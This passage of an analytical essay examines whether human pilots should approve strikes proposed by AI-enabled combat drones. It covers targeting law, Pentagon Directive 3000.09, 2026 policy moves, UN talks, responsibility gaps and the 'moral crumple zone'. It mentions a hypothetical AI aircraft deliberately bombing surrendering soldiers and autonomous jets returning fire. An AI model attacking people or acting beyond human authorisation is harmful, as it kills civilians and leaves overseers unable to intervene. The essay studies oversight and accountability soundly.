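Sparrow and Henschke also argue that deferring to the AI may be the right choice. An AI with data from several sensors can have a better view than the person, and overruling it could get people killed. The Vincennes case supports this, as does the finding that adding a person makes results worse when the AI alone outperforms the person. They add that in some battles every enemy fighter in an area may be a legitimate target, which makes the choice much simpler for software. Scharre would reply that somebody has to notice when the situation has changed, for example when an airliner strays into the area.

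The strongest claim in their article is that minotaurs will defeat centaurs. They support it with reasoning about speed, not with results from any contest between the two, and they accept that the contrast is overdrawn. Whether a force looks like a minotaur or a centaur depends on which part of it you examine. A pilot might follow software's advice about targets while a human commander decides whether to fight at all.

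### What a useful check needs

A pilot needs evidence that the software hasn't already interpreted, such as a radar return from the crewed fighter, a camera image or a report from another unit. The display should also show evidence against the software's conclusion, for example that a supposed fighter is climbing steadily along an airline route. A confidence percentage alone may not help much, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the human-AI team's results. Explanations made no significant difference either, although the 2026 analysis linked them to better performance than people managed alone.

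The pilot also needs time to use this evidence. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two clear radar tracks but too little to wait for a new image over a jammed link. Designers intend CCAs to give pilots extra seconds of clarity before they decide on a strike, according to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). But those seconds don't help if the pilot has to spend them answering requests from other jets.

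Giving the pilot more time to check isn't always worth the delay. Suppose a longer check raises the pilot's catch rate from 60% to 80% but also raises the losses from delay from 8% to 15%. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the longer check is better only if *H* exceeds about 6.5 *B*. It would make sense near an airline route but perhaps not over empty ocean where the only likely mistake is shooting at a decoy.

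Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. In an experiment on planning healthy meals, a similar method reduced excessive trust in the AI. A lead pilot's display could show the track and ask the pilot for a quick identification before revealing the software's answer. Doing this for every target would take too long in a fight, but it could work for unusual targets at long range.

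Pilots' training has to include incorrect requests that look correct. The Patriot crews had practised recognising threats but not false alarms, and a pilot who has seen only correct requests has no practice in refusing an incorrect one. Training also has to include correct requests that look strange, or pilots may learn to reject anything unfamiliar. Pilots have to stay good at identifying aircraft themselves, since the West Point figures suggest that poor identification lets through more errors than misplaced trust does.

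An air force could measure *c* and *v* in the same simulator sessions, but it would need many sessions. If 5% of 200 requests are wrong, a pilot faces only ten wrong ones, and stopping six of them would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Making half the requests wrong would give a more precise estimate much sooner, but pilots would soon learn to expect errors and might check far more carefully than they would in a war.

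## Whether human approval secures lawful use and accountability

Some mistaken attacks will happen however well pilots check. An honest mistake isn't automatically a crime under the law of armed conflict. Whether it is one depends on what the people involved knew at the time and what they did to find out more. Defenders of human approval expect it to make somebody do that checking and answer for the result.

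### One aircraft that may be an airliner

Suppose that during a war, a CCA detects a large aircraft 40 nautical miles away. The aircraft is flying at 430 knots towards a friendly tanker. It came from an airport that airlines share with the enemy air force, and its transponder, which would identify an airliner by radio, is silent. The CCA's software classifies it as an enemy surveillance aircraft with 90% confidence and sends the lead pilot a request to attack. Some surveillance aircraft are built from airliners (the E-7 is a modified Boeing 737), so the two can look alike on radar.

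Whether the attack would be lawful depends on the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Their standard version is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the basic rules.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. An airliner becomes one only if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Software can help apply this rule by comparing the aircraft's speed, height, heat and radar return with those of known types and by checking for military radio signals. But the sensor data may not show other relevant facts, such as whether the two sides agreed an hour ago to let evacuation flights leave, or whether the enemy is using airliners to move troops.

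Being 90% sure of the identification doesn't settle whether the attack is lawful either. The attackers must first do everything feasible to verify what the aircraft is. Only then can they multiply the 10% chance of error by 150 passengers and weigh the 15 expected deaths against the value of destroying a surveillance aircraft. The treaty sets no percentage at which they may stop verifying, and it requires them to treat people as civilians in cases of doubt.

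Proportionality still applies if the aircraft really is military. Suppose it is over a town, and the software estimates where the wreckage would fall, how many people live there, and that four of them would die. The attack is unlawful if that harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers expect. Whether it is excessive depends on how much it matters to stop this aircraft today, and on a moral judgement for which the law provides no formula. Engineers could program a formula, but then they or a commander would have made the judgement in advance, for a case they had never seen.

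Precaution means looking for ways to avoid civilian harm and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The team could call the aircraft on the emergency radio frequency, check its flight plan, or wait until it has passed the town. It could also send a CCA close enough to read its tail markings. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine can hold its fire in situations where a soldier would shoot to stay alive. This is a legal advantage of uncrewed aircraft, and it is compatible with human approval because a closer look gives the pilot better evidence for the decision.

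The Pentagon's law of war manual explains that these rules impose duties on people, not weapons. They don't require a pilot to approve every shot. A commander can make some judgements before take-off by approving an area or a type of target, provided the facts that justified the decision still hold when the jet fires.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, 2023), but it doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive regulates such weapons but doesn't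 ban them.

Developers must test autonomous weapons realistically, against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for input. Displays must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war.

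New autonomous weapons normally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A CCA that fires only at targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous, so it does not need this review. If Anduril or General Atomics added a mode in which the jet selected its own targets, the review would normally apply, even if pilots rarely used it.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect a crewed platform from sudden or massed attacks by engaging "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. A CCA that shoots down missiles heading for the lead fighter or for itself could therefore plausibly qualify. In a dogfight, the best defence may be to shoot at the enemy fighter first, but it is much less clear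 whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel.

Most of the argument about the directive concerns the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of 2012, and CNAS (2023), an American think tank, said the wording was central to the US position at the United Nations. American diplomats have defended its flexibility there, arguing that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a rule covering both missile defences and fighter jets, but it means the directive alone can't settle whether ten seconds, or two, is enough time for the pilot in the example.

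The Air Force's promise that only a human will decide on weapon release is stricter than the directive. The service could drop that promise without anyone amending the directive, although officials would still have to review any new mode that released weapons without a human decision.

### Whether the directive has changed

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as the Pentagon's policy. That version appears to remain the latest public one, so the Pentagon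 may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version could contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines to mean that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition. The memorandum also requires systems to respect the chain of command. Its section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but doesn't mention wrongful attacks.

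Military planners had already gone further in April, in a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the doctrine's predicted shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. The doctrine also suggests that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the official meant current practice, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

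Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill. The provision would bind the Pentagon only if it became law, and its effect would then depend largely on whether "authority" meant approving each shot or just ordering the mission.

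Written principles also don't guarantee that projects will follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten can't represent all 300. Still, the principles are meant to encourage monitoring, and these officials should have known whether it would continue.

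### The Red Cross, Britain, China and the UN

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has sought binding international rules since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. It would restrict the rest to clearly military objects, limit where and how long they operate, and require supervisors who can step in. Its position would probably rule out an autonomous attack near an airline route, but might permit one on an uncrewed enemy jet over empty ocean. The position is less clear on a crewed fighter, because the jet is a military object but the attack would probably kill the pilot.

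Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person may provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. In practice, the British position is close to the American one.

China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks describes an unacceptable weapon as lethal, free of human control for its whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A CCA that chose its own targets but obeyed a stop command would apparently fall outside that definition. We therefore can't infer much from China's support for a ban about whether its own jets will need human approval.

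Countries have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting them.

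Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Because the talks require consensus, any of those three can block an agreement. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons currently obliges an air force to keep a person in the loop, though the general law of targeting applies to every air force.

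### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the article on minotaurs, made the best-known argument that nobody could fairly answer for an autonomous weapon. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he imagines an aircraft under the direction of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
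2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users neither control nor fully predict.
3. Its programmers therefore can't fairly take the blame, especially if they warned that it might make mistakes.
4. Its commander can't either, because the commander's orders didn't determine whom it attacked.
5. The machine can't take the blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that can't suffer.
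6. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Critics usually dispute the third and fourth steps. A commander who can't predict exactly what a weapon will do can still know that it's dangerous. If tests show that the weapon's software mistakes airliners for surveillance aircraft in one case out of 50, a commander who sends the weapon to patrol an airline route is responsible for taking that risk. Developers are responsible if they hid the test results. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty.

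Frank Kendall made a version of this reply at the same 2023 conference where he said that a human in the loop would lose. He argued that societies enforce laws against people, not machines, so the task is to decide who is responsible for an AI's performance and what that person must do before anyone deploys it. On this view, accountability needs a named person with specific duties, but that person doesn't have to approve each shot.

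Kendall's answer works better for a CCA than for Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, because people choose a CCA's mission, area and permitted targets, and those decisions can be examined after a wrongful attack. The state would owe compensation for such an attack, but there might still be nobody who deserves punishment. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who relied in good faith on well-tested software may have committed none.

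Accountability can also fail when people make the decision. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States didn't prosecute the crew or accept legal liability, though in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. Sparrow could answer that there was at least a captain whose judgement an inquiry could examine. That is true and has some value, but human approval did not lead to the kind of accountability its defenders usually have in mind.

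Accountability also depends on finding out what happened. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system reached a recommendation. The Military Times report on his testimony also describes a Pentagon inspector general's review that found problems in the department's programme for reducing civilian harm, which had lost staff and the funding for its data platform. If nobody can establish whether the software, the pilot or a false track caused an attack, naming a responsible person in advance won't help much.

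### What would make human control meaningful

Campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" but disagree about what it is. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, gave one of the most precise definitions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
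- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others can rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

One way to test tracking is to change a fact and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the unidentified aircraft in the example is an evacuation flight that both sides have agreed to protect. If the software has been given the agreement and the jet does not fire, the system has tracked that reason. If only the pilot knows about the agreement and has time to refuse, the team as a whole has still tracked it. If the pilot approves without time to consider the agreement, the approval has not contributed to tracking.

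Tracing could lead to the pilot or to a commander who knew the software's weaknesses and chose where to use it. The definition therefore doesn't require a human in the loop, and an autonomous jet with well-chosen limits could satisfy both conditions. Making the jet wait for a pilot to press a button doesn't guarantee that it meets either one.

This is a better test than counting button presses, and an air force could partly run it in a simulator by changing one fact at a time. But the two philosophers don't specify how often a system has to respond correctly. A jet that spares evacuation flights 99 times out of 100 tracks the reason for sparing them fairly well, but a government would have to decide whether that is enough. The simulator would also test only the reasons its designers thought of.

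### The pilot as a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The public and the courts focus on the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over what happened, and the company or institution that built the system escapes most of the criticism.

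Suppose six CCAs each send a request to attack an aircraft, and the lead pilot has five seconds before the enemy can fire, or 0.83 seconds per request. If 5% of proposed attacks are wrong, as in the earlier example, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the six is wrong. The pilot can't check them all, so he or she can realistically only approve everything, refuse everything, or check one and guess about the rest.

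Suppose a pilot supervising six autonomous jets approves all six of their requests to attack, and one target is an airliner. Investigators will find a recording of a trained officer authorising the attack. They could easily conclude that the pilot made a terrible mistake, although the more important decisions came earlier, when other people assigned six jets to one pilot, designed a display that made approving quicker than checking, and sent the team near an airline route. If the pilot had refused all six requests and the enemy had shot down a tanker, the pilot might have taken the blame for that too.

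A fairer court might judge the pilot only on what was possible in five seconds and find that the pilot did nothing wrong. But if the developers and commanders had pointed to the pilot's approval as their safeguard, the acquittal would leave the same gap in responsibility that Sparrow described. An approval step that nobody can perform properly can therefore produce a scapegoat or leave nobody to blame. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

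In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. No AI was involved. Iranian officials said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors for the approval he needed, and had ten seconds to decide. A court later sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. A Canadian investigation was much more critical of senior Iranian officials, who had kept the airspace open to airliners while expecting an American attack.

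The operator in that case bore some blame, since he fired without the required approval. Elish's argument is also consistent with some operators being at fault, because some could refuse a request and don't, out of carelessness or habit. Investigators can distinguish them from operators who couldn't refuse only if they know how long the pilot had, what the display showed and how many other requests were waiting. An air force that wants approval to support accountability should record all three. It should also decide before the flight who is responsible when requests arrive faster than one person can judge them.

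### Whether competition will remove the human

Many people who accept all this still think human approval can't last, because they expect that rivals will drop it and that a state that keeps it will lose battles to one that doesn't.

The prediction that needing human approval puts a team at a disadvantage in battle is most plausible when the team has only seconds to shoot. But nobody has publicly reported a battle, or even a realistic trial, between two teams that differed only in whether they needed approval.

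Evidence about rivals is also thin. Trump's memorandum asserts that competitors use military AI with little regard for appropriate human oversight, but gives no examples. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists at the Geneva talks said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. The evidence that fear of falling behind affects policy is much stronger. The American targeting doctrine names adversaries' progress as a reason to consider complete autonomy, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Both are public, so Chinese planners can take them into account when setting their own policy.

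Each government might prefer that both sides require human approval, but neither can easily check that the other does. Approval is harder to verify than a missile count because whether a jet waits for a person is a software setting, which an air force could change after inspectors leave.

A state could, however, build and test an autonomous mode, require human approval in peacetime and during crises, and allow the mode only in a major war. This would remove much of the supposed disadvantage of requiring approval. But commanders might then switch the mode on just as a crisis was turning into a war, when a mistake could do the most damage.

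Suppose two countries' jets meet 20 times a day during a year of tension, and at each meeting there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one side's software wrongly decides to attack. Over 7,300 meetings, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 52%. If a person must approve each attack and catches 60% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to about 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an error rate that seems negligible in a battle can be alarming in peacetime, when waiting ten seconds usually does no harm.

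One shot doesn't have to start a war, but the danger grows if both sides' jets return fire automatically, because several aircraft could be shot down before either government hears about it. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame they ran. That was one game with human players, and no such exchange between autonomous aircraft has occurred.

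Uncrewed aircraft could also make some crises less dangerous, because shooting one down doesn't kill anyone. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike, but he had several hours to reconsider and called it off. He said it would have killed an estimated 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Shooting down an uncrewed jet wouldn't kill a pilot either, but a jet with orders to return fire would fire back before a president could reconsider.
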